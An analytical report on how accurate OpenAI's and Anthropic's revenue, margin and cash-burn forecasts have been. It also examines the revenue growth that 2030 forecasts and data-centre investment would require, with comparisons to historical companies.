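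The story is only one case, chosen because the method worked. Flyvbjerg and colleagues write that the method has proved more accurate than conventional forecasting, and they cite psychological experiments in which people forecast better after considering similar cases. But they knew of no genuine reference class forecasts of travel demand, so they could not show that the method improves such forecasts. The SPAC studies offer some indirect support. Dambra and colleagues found that the businesses projecting the fastest growth were somewhat more likely to miss their forecasts in the first annual results, although the link weakened once they allowed for past revenue. However, promoters might adapt to the method by doubling their traffic forecasts if they know that officials will halve them.

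A more serious objection is that a transformative technology has no good reference class. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that precedents for unfamiliar technologies are hard to find, and that reference class forecasting can miss outcomes outside all past experience. The choice of class can then determine the corrected forecast. A revenue forecast of $100 billion becomes $49 billion if corrected for the error in the rail forecasts, $80 billion for the error in the forecasts of six British railways in 1836, $110 billion for the error in the road forecasts, and $12 trillion for the error in AT&T's forecast of mobile subscribers.

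Past growth rates can mislead in the same way. Anthropic's run rate rose from about $9 billion to $65 billion in the first seven months of 2026. Hardly any company in Chan and colleagues' sample can have grown that fast at that size, so a forecast based on that sample in January would have been much too low.

This is a good reason to distrust any single adjusted figure for a new technology, but not a reason to return to the company's own forecast. Some features of the older cases have little to do with the technology. A company that must raise money before it can build has the same incentive to exaggerate whether it is laying track or installing chips, and investors choosing among many such companies face the same winner's curse. The disagreement between reference classes also helps indicate how wide a range should be. People asked for a range will probably make it too narrow. The finance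 chiefs' ranges would have had to be nearly three times as wide to match the historical spread of stock returns, and stock returns have far more precedents than AI revenue.

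## How have OpenAI's and Anthropic's forecasts turned out?

OpenAI and Anthropic have sold AI models for only a few years, so their record as forecasters is short. Anthropic's revenue has usually exceeded its forecasts, and on two occasions it was more than double the forecast. OpenAI forecast its 2025 revenue almost exactly, but in November 2026 its revenue run rate was about a fifth below what it had expected. Both companies' cost forecasts turned out worse than their revenue forecasts. Their forecasts for 2027 and later can't be checked yet, and those matter most to a company ordering data centres that take years to build.

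Nearly all the forecasts became public through leaks, often from people who had seen presentations to investors. The figures for actual results are more reliable. Anthropic's come mostly from the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026 and amended a week later. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's figures for 2025 come from audited accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI's figures for 2026 were also leaked.

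| Date of forecast | Company and quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Anthropic, recognised revenue in 2025 (base case) | $2bn | $4.585bn | 2.3 |
| Early 2025 | Anthropic, recognised revenue in 2025 (optimistic case) | $4bn | $4.585bn | 1.15 |
| Early 2025 | OpenAI, recognised revenue in 2025 | $13bn | $13.07bn | 1.01 |
| October 2025 | Anthropic, run rate at the end of 2025 | $9bn | about $9bn | 1.0 |
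| October 2025 | Anthropic, run rate in 2026 | up to $26bn | $65bn by the end of July | at least 2.5 |
| By early June 2026 | Anthropic, recognised revenue in the second quarter | $10.9bn | $11.555bn | 1.06 |
| By early June 2026 | Anthropic, run rate at the end of July | over $50bn | $65bn | up to 1.3 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, recognised revenue in 2026 | about $36bn | about $35bn (latest estimate) | 0.97 |
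| Unknown | OpenAI, run rate at the end of November 2026 | about $62bn | about $50bn | 0.8 |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's actual revenue was between 1.0 and 2.5 times what they had forecast about a year ahead, and between 0.8 and 1.3 times what they had forecast closer to the time. As with the SPAC projections, errors were larger for forecasts made further ahead. But the SPAC businesses mostly forecast too much revenue, and neither AI company did so a year ahead. Selection probably explains much of this difference, because companies that grow as large as these two will often have beaten their early forecasts.

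### Anthropic's forecasts were too low

At the start of 2025, Anthropic had an annual revenue run rate of about $1 billion. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the company forecast revenue of $2 billion for the year in its base case and $4 billion in its optimistic case. The run rate had passed $4 billion by about July, and revenue for the year was 15% above the optimistic case.

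In October 2025 Anthropic set new goals of a $9 billion revenue run rate by the end of the year, which it reached, and up to $26 billion in 2026. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic hits $9B revenue run rate in 2025* (2026) counted the first result as a disappointment, because Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had suggested that revenue would grow tenfold and it grew about ninefold.

The second goal was far too low. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic targets gigantic $26 billion in revenue by the end of 2026* doubted that it was achievable, partly because businesses seemed to be adopting AI more slowly. The article also compared Anthropic's run rate with OpenAI's full-year revenue, which made Anthropic look larger than it was. Anthropic beat the goal whether measured by run rate or recognised revenue. Its run rate had passed $30 billion by April 6, 2026, according to company statements that Willison collected,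 and its recognised revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion.

Extrapolating from Anthropic's recent growth would also have produced an inaccurate forecast. Its run rate grew by about 46% a month between the end of December and early April. At that pace, it would have reached about $400 billion by the end of October, about five times the $80 billion estimated by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. On Sacra's estimate, growth slowed to about 7% a month between July and October. A forecast based on Anthropic's goal from the previous autumn would have been about a third of Sacra's October figure.

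Anthropic's shorter-term forecasts were more accurate, but they were also easier to make. When Your AI Reference (2026) reported the company's $10.9 billion forecast for the second quarter in early June, two-thirds of the quarter was over. The forecast that Anthropic's run rate would pass $50 billion by the end of July was even easier. The run rate had grown by more than half between early April and May, when it passed $47 billion, so it needed to grow by only about 6% more.

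Anthropic's sales may also be harder to forecast than OpenAI's. In mid-2025, almost all of OpenAI's revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions, while most of Anthropic's came from developers who paid by usage. A subscriber who doubles their use of ChatGPT usually pays the same monthly fee, but a software company that doubles its use of Claude pays about twice as much. A few large customers can therefore change Anthropic's revenue substantially. Its five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

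Cursor, which makes a programming tool, was one of Anthropic's biggest customers in 2025. The Information reported that Cursor was trying to rely less on Anthropic's models, so Anthropic's dependence on a few large customers could also have made its forecast too high.

### Anthropic's results in 2026

Anthropic more than doubled its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and made its first quarterly operating profit, as it had told investors to expect. It made a loss again in the third quarter.

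| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.73bn | $11.56bn | $16.96bn |
| Growth from the previous quarter | | 144% | 47% |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.67bn | +$0.97bn | −$0.57bn |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |
| Compute cost per dollar of revenue | | 48 cents | 58 cents |

The adjusted margin excludes stock-based compensation and non-cash charitable contributions. The first-quarter loss is the half-year result (a loss) minus the second-quarter profit.

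Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentages. Quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, to $17.0 billion, after rising by $6.8 billion in the second. Lower prices can explain only some of this $1.4 billion difference. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) cites a reduction of about $600 million from cheaper new models and contractual discounts.

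Compute mattered more to profit. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose 77% to $9.9 billion while revenue rose 47%. If Anthropic had still spent 48 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue, it would have saved about $1.7 billion and made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion, even after the $2.0 billion charge for matching donations.

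Anthropic may lose some of its revenue as it enforces its usage policies. It estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who it later found had broken those policies. Anyone extending the 2026 figures into 2027 has to estimate how much of this revenue the company will lose.

The prospectus also warned that losses would continue. Anthropic filed it almost four weeks after the third quarter ended, so managers must have already had a good idea of the result. The third-quarter loss is therefore not evidence that the company forecasts its losses well.

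### OpenAI's revenue forecasts for 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's forecast of $13 billion for 2025 was wrong by less than 1%. About 9% of its revenue came from two of its own investors, $303 million from Microsoft and $867 million from SoftBank, the Japanese investment group. Without them, revenue would have been $11.9 billion, giving a forecast ratio of 0.92. But investors can be genuine customers, so it isn't obvious that their payments should be left out. SoftBank had promised to buy $3 billion of OpenAI's products a year from 2025. If OpenAI was counting on the full amount, its other customers must have spent about $2 billion more than it expected.

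The accurate revenue forecast was little help in judging profit. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, which left an operating loss of $20.9 billion.

In a July presentation to a partner in a computing deal, OpenAI forecast 2026 revenue of about $36 billion. By early December it expected about $35 billion, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). This was still about 16% more than an earlier forecast, which must therefore have been about $30 billion. OpenAI had about $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter and expected nearly $13 billion in the fourth, almost as much as in all of 2025.

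### From $70 billion to $50 billion

In late summer 2026, press reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $68 billion or nearly $70 billion. On October 8, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had told prospective investors it was approaching $50 billion. The gap came from accounting, not lost sales. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that the higher figure counted partner sales gross, for comparison with Anthropic's, while the lower one counted them net.

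Whether partner sales are booked gross or net can decide which company looks bigger. Booked gross, Anthropic's run rate for July was $65 billion, slightly less than OpenAI's on the same basis. Booked net, it would be between $58 billion and $61 billion, according to the estimate given to Axios, well above OpenAI's $50 billion. However, the figures come from different months, and OpenAI's run rate grew by 77% in the third quarter.

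OpenAI ended November with a run rate of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal expectations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That shortfall implies the company had expected about $62 billion. A reader who compared that expectation with the older figure of $70 billion would have concluded that OpenAI had beaten its forecast by 12%.

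OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes a formula that combines income from active subscriptions with a full-year projection of usage fees.

The *Journal*'s sources partly blamed the stall on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. Existing customers had also stopped increasing their spending. Google and Amazon had just released models that users liked, and Anthropic was strong among business customers. OpenAI replied that it was growing rapidly and that the run rate of its business products had doubled in the third quarter. But the stall began around the end of that quarter, so the reply does not address it.

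It is too early to know whether OpenAI's forecast was wrong about when growth would come or about how much there would be. If customers only disliked one model, a better one could bring the growth back a few months late, but if they have moved to rivals permanently, OpenAI overestimated its share of the market, as many dot-com retailers did.

The stall makes little difference to revenue in 2026. A run rate of $50 billion for a whole quarter produces $12.5 billion, close to the nearly $13 billion OpenAI expected. It matters much more for 2027, when OpenAI expects about $105 billion. To reach that total from a run rate of $50 billion in December, its sales would have to grow by about 11% every month. They would have needed to grow by about 8% a month if the run rate had been $62 billion. OpenAI has given investors the $105 billion forecast while trying to complete a $20 billion funding round,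 so it has a strong reason to present a high number.

### Margins, cash and compute

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, which for an AI company are mostly the costs of running its models. OpenAI expected a gross margin of 46% in 2025 but got 33%, down from 40% in 2024. In December 2025, Anthropic expected a margin of 40%, up from −94% in 2024 but 10 percentage points below its earlier goal, according to The Information.

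The table restates these margins as costs. For costs, a ratio above 1 means that the company spent more than it forecast.

| Quantity | Earlier forecast or plan | Result or latest figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, direct costs per $100 of revenue in 2025 | $54 | $67 | 1.24 |
| Anthropic, direct costs per $100 of revenue in 2025 | $50 | $60 (company estimate) | 1.20 |
| OpenAI, cash burn in 2026 | $25bn (February 2026) | $45bn (December 2026) | 1.8 |
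| OpenAI, compute spending up to 2030 | about $600bn (February 2026) | about $856bn (July 2026) | 1.43 |

Anthropic missed its margin projection because inference, which means running models to answer customers' requests, cost 23% more than projected. The overrun occurred because the company prioritized keeping its service available over keeping costs low. If inference made up all of the direct costs, this overrun would reduce a planned margin of 50% to 38.5%, close to the 40% that Anthropic expected.

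Anthropic's low revenue forecasts probably contributed to its higher compute costs. A company that underestimates demand contracts for too little compute, and must then either turn customers away or rent more at short notice. Anthropic rented more in the third quarter of 2026, at a much higher price. A company can therefore exceed its revenue forecast and still fall short of its profit forecast.

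This can't explain OpenAI's low margin in 2025, because its revenue was almost exactly as forecast. Free users may partly explain it. In late 2025 ChatGPT had about 800 million active users, according to Tom's Hardware, and only about 5% of them paid. If the others used it more than OpenAI had planned for, costs would have risen without adding subscription revenue.

OpenAI's forecast of cash burn, or how much more cash it spends than it takes in, was even less accurate. In February 2026 the company expected to burn $25 billion during the year, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. It burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, but by December it expected to burn $45 billion for the year, an average of nearly $14 billion in each of the last three quarters. OpenAI had once projected that level of annual burn for 2028, according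 to *OpenAI Reportedly Expects to Burn $45 Billion in 2026* (Pritchard, 2026).

The ratio of 1.8 somewhat exaggerates the error, because cash burn is spending minus the cash coming in, so an error in forecasting spending is a larger percentage of burn than of spending. If revenue roughly equals the cash coming in, OpenAI originally planned to spend about $55 billion in 2026 ($30 billion of revenue plus $25 billion of burn). It now expects to spend about $80 billion, or 45% more. Its revenue forecast rose by about $5 billion, enough to cover only a fifth of the increase.

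OpenAI chose some of that extra spending, which came mainly from large compute agreements and hardware development, including a custom AI chip and a consumer device. It still has to find the money, but it may get more capacity and more products in return, unlike a railway promoter who underestimated the cost of a line and paid more for the same line.

OpenAI's figures for its compute plan have also changed. In February 2026 it told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, and presented this as a reduction. The July presentation gave about $856 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that the first figure covered compute and the second covered "computing power and infrastructure", so part of the increase may come from a wider definition. Another figure from earlier in 2026 put compute agreements up to 2030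 at about $750 billion. The differences could mean that the plan grew or that each figure covered slightly different costs.

OpenAI's forecast of total cash burn from 2026 to 2030 fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July, even though its compute plan grew. This was possible because partners finance much of the construction, which keeps the cost out of OpenAI's cash flow at first. The partners will expect OpenAI to pay for the capacity later.

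The July forecast could still be right despite the increase in 2026. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, which would leave $193 billion for 2028 through 2030. That is about $64 billion a year, far more than it is burning now.

### Forecasts that are not due yet

| Date of forecast | Quantity | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| By mid-2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic, combined revenue in 2027 (optimistic) | $85bn |
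| April 2025 | OpenAI, revenue in 2029 | $125bn to $129bn |
| About spring 2026 | OpenAI, revenue in 2030 | $284bn |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, revenue in 2030 | $350bn |
| By December 2026 | OpenAI, revenue in 2027 | about $105bn |

Both companies are well ahead of the path that the 2025 forecasts required. Together they had about $27 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If their quarterly revenue stayed at that level through 2027, they would take in $108 billion that year, 27% more than their combined optimistic forecast.

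Battelle (2025), in *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!*, called OpenAI's forecast for 2029 "fantasy". OpenAI's revenue was less than $4 billion in 2024, so it would have to roughly double every year for five years to meet the forecast. The fastest growth Battelle could find for comparison was about 70% a year at Google in the five years from 2003, nearly 50% a year at Facebook around the time it went public, and 39% a year at Apple from 2003 to 2008.

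This was a small exercise in reference class forecasting, and it would have given a very poor forecast for the first two years. At Google's growth rate, OpenAI's revenue would have risen from $4 billion to less than $12 billion in 2026. OpenAI expects about three times that. To reach $129 billion in 2029, it now needs to grow by about 54% a year, which is slower than Google grew.

Google's growth, still one of the best cases on record, started from $1.5 billion rather than $35 billion. A strong start is only weak evidence of a market's eventual size, as early mobile phone sales showed. In mid-2025, The Information argued that the two companies' recent growth left "no choice" but to take their projections for the next couple of years seriously. That was good advice for 2026, but the argument is much less convincing for 2030.

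OpenAI has raised its long-range forecasts as its sales have grown. Its July 2026 forecast for 2030 is 23% higher than the one from around spring, and its compute plan grew by 43% between February and July. So far it has not cut its published long-range revenue forecasts by a comparable amount, even though its run rate stalled in the autumn.

Some observers think OpenAI should stop making such forecasts. Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, asked how anyone could take a revenue forecast for 2030 seriously, and recalled that the investor Jim Chanos had suggested OpenAI's projections might be "just guesses". They may well be, but a company that orders years of compute has to assume some level of revenue, and outsiders can't check that assumption if the company keeps it secret.

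Peers was particularly doubtful about advertising. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT only in February 2026, yet it forecast advertising revenue of $2.4 billion for that year, $11 billion for 2027 and $102 billion for 2030. The 2030 figure was more than a third of the total revenue it then expected for that year. In December the company described its advertising business as "scaling rapidly" but gave no figure. The 2026 forecast can be checked once the year ends, and the result will be the first real evidence of whether the forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are plausible.

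## What would have to happen for the AI forecasts for 2030 to come true?

OpenAI has forecast revenue of $350 billion for 2030, about ten times what it expects for 2026. It would have to grow at a rate that very few companies of its size have kept up for even a year or two, and investors would have to cover its losses in the meantime. The AI industry needs far more than $350 billion to pay for the data centres it is planning, so many AI investors could lose money even if OpenAI meets its forecast.

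### How fast revenue would have to grow

The $350 billion is a full year's revenue rather than a run rate, which changes how fast OpenAI has to grow. 鲍 (2026), in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*, a Chinese summary of the *Financial Times* report on OpenAI's presentation, gives total revenue of about $840 billion for 2026 to 2030, a sum that would make no sense if the yearly figures were run rates.

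| Starting point | End point | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate of $50bn, end of November 2026 | Run rate of $350bn four years later | 63% |
| Run rate of $50bn, end of November 2026 | Revenue of $350bn in calendar 2030 | 72% |
| Revenue of $35bn in 2026 | Revenue of $350bn in 2030 | 78% |

A year's revenue roughly matches the run rate in the middle of that year, so OpenAI has about three and a half years, rather than four, to reach a run rate of $350 billion. It therefore needs to grow about 72% a year from now on, which would take its run rate to around $450 billion by the end of 2030. The 78% figure is higher because it starts from the average for 2026, which OpenAI has already passed.

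Anthropic's longest-range forecast to become public seems to be for 2028, when it expects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion, as Wang (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. To meet the forecast, revenue would have to grow by about 75% a year for just under two years.

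Usage would have to grow much faster than revenue if prices keep falling. According to 鲍, OpenAI has cut its prices sharply to win business customers from Anthropic and to compete with cheap models that anyone can download. If its average price halved every year, usage would have to grow 3.4-fold each year for revenue to grow 72%.

### How often companies grow that fast

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, reports that very few technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue grow by over 100% a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown that fast with many times that revenue. Only 2% of the listed American companies that Chan and colleagues studied increased their sales by more than about 40% a year over five years, and most of those companies were much smaller than OpenAI.

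The table shows sales at five of the best-known fast-growing companies for four years after their annual sales first passed $10 billion or $50 billion. The figures come from the companies' annual reports.

| Company | First year above the threshold | Four years later | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Above $10bn* | | | |
| Google | $10.6bn (2006) | $29.3bn | 29% |
| Facebook | $12.5bn (2014) | $55.8bn | 45% |
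| Tesla | $11.8bn (2017) | $53.8bn | 46% |
| *Above $50bn* | | | |
| Apple | $65.2bn (2010) | $182.8bn | 29% |
| Amazon | $61.1bn (2012) | $136.0bn | 22% |

These five companies are hand-picked successes, so a typical company of that size grew much more slowly, and even these five came nowhere near 72%. The chipmaker Nvidia did grow faster than 72%, with sales rising 88% a year, from $60.9 billion in the year to January 2024 to about $216 billion two years later. But that growth came mostly from companies buying chips for AI data centres, so it is weak evidence of how quickly those companies' own customers will spend.

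So far OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than any of these companies did. Their combined run rate tripled in 2024 and grew more than fourfold in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The historical record gives good reason to expect their growth to slow, but little indication of when.

### One burst of growth or several

You and Bye set out two ways to read these figures. The first is that growth in 2026 was a temporary burst. Around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, AI coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, became good enough for many companies to spend heavily on them. On this reading, growth should fall back once most software companies have bought them.

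OpenAI's revenue growth has already slowed once. Epoch AI's *OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) found that revenue grew at a rate of 13.8-fold a year between March and December 2023, after ChatGPT took off, and then at 3.2-fold a year until August 2025.

Alternatively, coding may be one of a series of uses, each with its own S-curve. Chatbots came first, then coding agents, and better models might next be used for long projects or other office work. Each new use would start growing before the previous one levelled off, so total revenue could keep rising quickly for years.

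The disagreement is partly about how much of the growth came from diffusion, meaning more people using what models could already do, and how much came from better models. Diffusion slows after a few years because a product runs out of new customers. Growth from better models can continue as long as the models keep improving and each improvement opens up work that customers will pay for. Both have played a large part since 2023, according to You and Bye, who don't choose between the two explanations.

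Growth slowed in the second half of 2026. Sacra's estimate of Anthropic's October run rate and OpenAI's figure of about $50 billion for its own run rate add up to $130 billion, roughly 24% more than three months earlier. That is a pace of about 2.4-fold a year, compared with 7.5-fold between January and August. The total is rough because the two companies count partner sales differently. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would be more than enough to meet both companies' forecasts if it lasted, but OpenAI's run rate barely changed in October and November.

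This slowdown is compatible with both readings, because a series of S-curves can have pauses between them. Slowdowns have also misled people before. Early in 2026, Epoch AI noticed that Anthropic's growth had fallen from 10-fold to 7-fold a year and suggested that it might have started slowing down. Anthropic then more than tripled its run rate in a single quarter. A breakdown of revenue by use would be better evidence. If coding still accounts for most of the growth at the end of 2027, the temporary burst will look more likely.

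The forecast for 2030 depends heavily on what happens in 2027. A maturing company usually triples, then doubles, then grows by 50% and finally by 20% to 30% a year, according to You and Bye. The table applies that path to OpenAI, with 25% as the last step, and then shows what happens if OpenAI has already stopped tripling.

| OpenAI revenue | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
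| Tripling in 2027 | $35bn | $105bn | $210bn | $315bn | $394bn |
| Only doubling in 2027 | $35bn | $70bn | $105bn | $131bn | $164bn |

OpenAI's forecast of $105 billion for 2027 matches the first path exactly, and that path leads to more than $350 billion in 2030 even though growth slows every year. If revenue only doubles in 2027 and the rest of the slowdown also comes a year early, revenue in 2030 is less than half the forecast. The forecast is consistent with the usual pattern of slowing growth, but revenue would have to triple for one more year, starting from a stalled run rate.

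### How much revenue would pay for the data centres

Two Stanford economists, Bernstein and Cummings (2026), give the most detailed public estimate in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*. They studied six "hyperscalers", companies that build the largest data centres: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. They estimate that these companies have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion in revenue from it.

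Their method is a discounted cash flow model, which counts a dollar received in the future as worth less than a dollar today. It works like this:

1. Take the companies' actual and planned AI spending as given.
2. Choose a discount rate. For the low estimate this is the company's cost of capital, the average return that its lenders and shareholders require.
3. Find the revenue that would pay back the spending at that rate before the chips wear out or become obsolete, which technology companies generally expect after five or six years.
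4. For the high estimate, require the AI investments to earn as much as the company's existing businesses.

The six companies would need $2.4 trillion to $3.8 trillion of revenue over six years to justify their spending so far. If they also spend $5.7 trillion between 2026 and 2030, as industry forecasts suggest, they will need $13.1 trillion to $18.7 trillion over ten years. $13.1 trillion is about as much revenue as they earned from all their businesses in the past ten years.

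In *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, Bernstein and Cummings (2026) then compared their result with several others that a journalist at *The Economist* had collected. These estimates put the extra AI revenue that companies need by 2030 at $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion a year, five or six times what they earn from AI now. That multiple implies a generous count of current revenue, around $500 billion. In their September article, Bernstein and Cummings implied that the six hyperscalers would make only about $180 billion from AI in 2026. Revenue would have to grow 13- to 17-fold from that base, roughly doubling every year for four years, compared with growth of 50% to 57% a year from the higher base.

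Bernstein and Cummings calculated that the hyperscalers need three to four-and-a-half times as much AI revenue next year as this year. That calculation covers one year. A reader of Peck (2026), *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, might conclude that revenue must triple every year for a decade, but the forecasts for 2030 do not require that growth, which would multiply revenue by about 59,000.

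Bernstein and Cummings find it striking that the estimates are so close. But the analysts probably all started from the same companies' spending plans, which makes the agreement less reassuring. Other estimates are also much further apart. Analysts at J.P. Morgan thought $650 billion a year would justify $5 trillion of investment over five years, according to *After the AI Crash* (2026). That looks too low, because if two-thirds of the investment goes on chips and related equipment that last five years, the equipment alone will lose about $670 billion of value a year.

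Between 2025 and 2026, the consultancy Bain roughly tripled its estimate of the revenue AI needs. Bain & Company (2025), in *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend*, expected the industry to need $2 trillion a year by 2030 and to fall $800 billion short. In its 2026 report, Bain estimated that AI must become a $6 trillion market by 2031 to keep up with current spending, and identified possible sources for about $1.5 trillion of that, according to Talking Points Memo's *Bain & Company Brainstorms Where The AI Revenue’s Gonna Come From*. The two reports may define the market differently, but companies have also greatly increased their planned spending, which raises the revenue they need.

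Forecasts of AI revenue are well below most of these requirements. Citi (2025), in *AI*, forecast revenue of $780 billion in 2030. This forecast may well prove too low, because it is more than a year old and Citi expected only $43 billion for 2025.

Adding OpenAI's $350 billion to the hyperscalers' revenue and comparing the total with $2.4 trillion would count some dollars twice, because OpenAI pays much of what it earns to the companies that supply its compute. OpenAI plans to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure up to 2030, an average of some $170 billion a year. Even if all of that went to the six hyperscalers, they would need more than $2 trillion a year from other customers.

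AI revenue may also be the wrong measure of returns for some of these companies. Research Affiliates' *Moat or Mirage* argues that a hyperscaler might lose more by investing too little than by investing too much. If Google spends $100 billion on AI and keeps customers who would have left its search engine, that return never appears as new AI revenue. This is a fair objection to the estimates for Google or Microsoft, but it doesn't apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, which have no older business to protect.

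### Chip life, margins and discount rates

Excluding power and financing, $100 billion of chips that last five years cost their owner $20 billion a year. The same amount of optical fibre that lasts 25 years costs $4 billion a year. If investors also require a return of 10% a year, the chips have to earn $26.4 billion a year after running costs, and the fibre $11.0 billion. The gap narrows because investors wait longer to get their money back from the fibre.

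Chips leave much less room for a timing error than fibre does. If customers pay nothing for the first five years and then pay what the owner had expected, the owner of the fibre still recovers about 58% of the investment, again at 10%, but the owner of the chips recovers nothing. New technologies can easily take longer than five years to spread. Bernstein and Cummings note that electricity supplied only 5% of mechanical power in 1900 and took another 30 years to reach 80%. An AI company facing a similar delay would have to replace its chips five or six times.

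A data centre's building and power infrastructure last longer than its computing equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) puts the cost of a 200-megawatt AI campus at about $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is computing equipment, $2.2 billion the building and $0.4 billion the power infrastructure. If the equipment lasts five years and the rest lasts 25, each $100 billion of such campuses costs about $15 billion a year before power and financing, which is closer to the annual cost of chips alone than to that of fibre.

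The revenue that an investment of *C* must earn each year depends on the required return *r*, the life of the asset in years *n*, and the margin *m*, which here means the share of revenue left after running costs but before the cost of the chips:

revenue = *C* × *r* / [*m* × (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)]

The table applies this to $100 billion of chips.

| Change | Required return | Chip life | Margin | Revenue needed per year |
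|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 5 years | 50% | $53bn |
| Higher return | 15% | 5 years | 50% | $60bn |
| Shorter life | 10% | 3 years | 50% | $80bn |
| Longer life | 10% | 8 years | 50% | $37bn |
| Lower margin | 10% | 5 years | 25% | $106bn |

The starting case is only an illustration, but applying it to the hyperscalers' $5.7 trillion gives total revenue of about $15 trillion, within Bernstein and Cummings' range. Peck notes that their analysis assumes the cost of capital will not rise much, although interest rates are rising. This matters fairly little for chips, because they have to earn back their cost within a few years. A price war that halved the margin would matter far more.

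The discount rate matters much more for the value of the AI companies, because their investors are paying for profits in the distant future. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) calculates how much revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need after ten years to justify the prices investors paid in spring 2026, which valued OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion. Peterson's margin is the cash left after all costs, taxes and investment, so it is lower than the one in the table above.

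| Discount rate | Eventual cash margin | OpenAI revenue in year ten | Anthropic revenue in year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | $1,321bn | $1,469bn |
| 15% | 40% | $797bn | $879bn |
| 10% | 25% | $571bn | $638bn |
| 10% | 40% | $347bn | $386bn |

The required revenue varies almost fourfold across defensible assumptions. In the 15% and 25% case, about three-quarters of each company's value comes from cash it would earn after the tenth year.

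In the most favourable case, OpenAI would need $347 billion in revenue in about 2036, which is almost the same as its forecast for 2030. With a 15% discount rate and a 25% margin, it would need $1,321 billion, so it would have to meet its 2030 forecast and then grow by 25% a year for six years. To account for heavy early losses, Peterson replaced the first five years of cash flow with the $278 billion deficit that OpenAI expects, which raised the revenue needed to $1,632 billion.

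Even a 25% margin is a long way off. Bernstein and Cummings calculate that OpenAI lost $1.60 for each dollar of revenue in 2025 and Anthropic lost $1.76. Anthropic has since come much closer to breaking even, but customers can switch to cheaper models, which limits how much either company can charge.

### Who gains if the industry builds too much

People who expect AI investors to lose money often add that society will benefit anyway. HB Wealth's *Bubbles and Breakthroughs* (2026) summarises the economist Carlota Perez's well-known version of this idea. In her account, new technologies first go through an installation phase, when investors speculate and companies build infrastructure. This phase often ends in a crash. In the deployment phase that follows, the technology spreads and users gain more than the original investors do. For example, when canal companies went bankrupt in the 1790s,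 their waterways remained.

Railways and fibre broadly fit this account. Railway passengers paid lower fares than promoters had forecast, and Britain kept the lines that had ruined some of their shareholders. Fibre prices fell after the telecoms crash, which helped any business that sent a lot of data. Mark Zandi, an economist at Moody's, said in Pringle (2026), *AI investors face a ‘looming math problem,’ warns top economist*, that investors were right about the internet's potential but many still lost a lot of money.

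Users usually get most of the benefit even without a crash. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the gains from new technology in American business between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers, because competitors copied the innovations and prices fell. In Peterson's calculation with a 15% discount rate and a 25% margin, OpenAI and Anthropic would together generate about $700 billion of free cash in year ten. If that were 2.2% of the gains from their technology, the total would be about $32 trillion a year, roughly the size of the American economy. The comparison is crude, since part of the cash would be an ordinary return on capital, which Nordhaus leaves out. But it suggests that the two companies would have to keep a much larger share of the gains than most innovators have.

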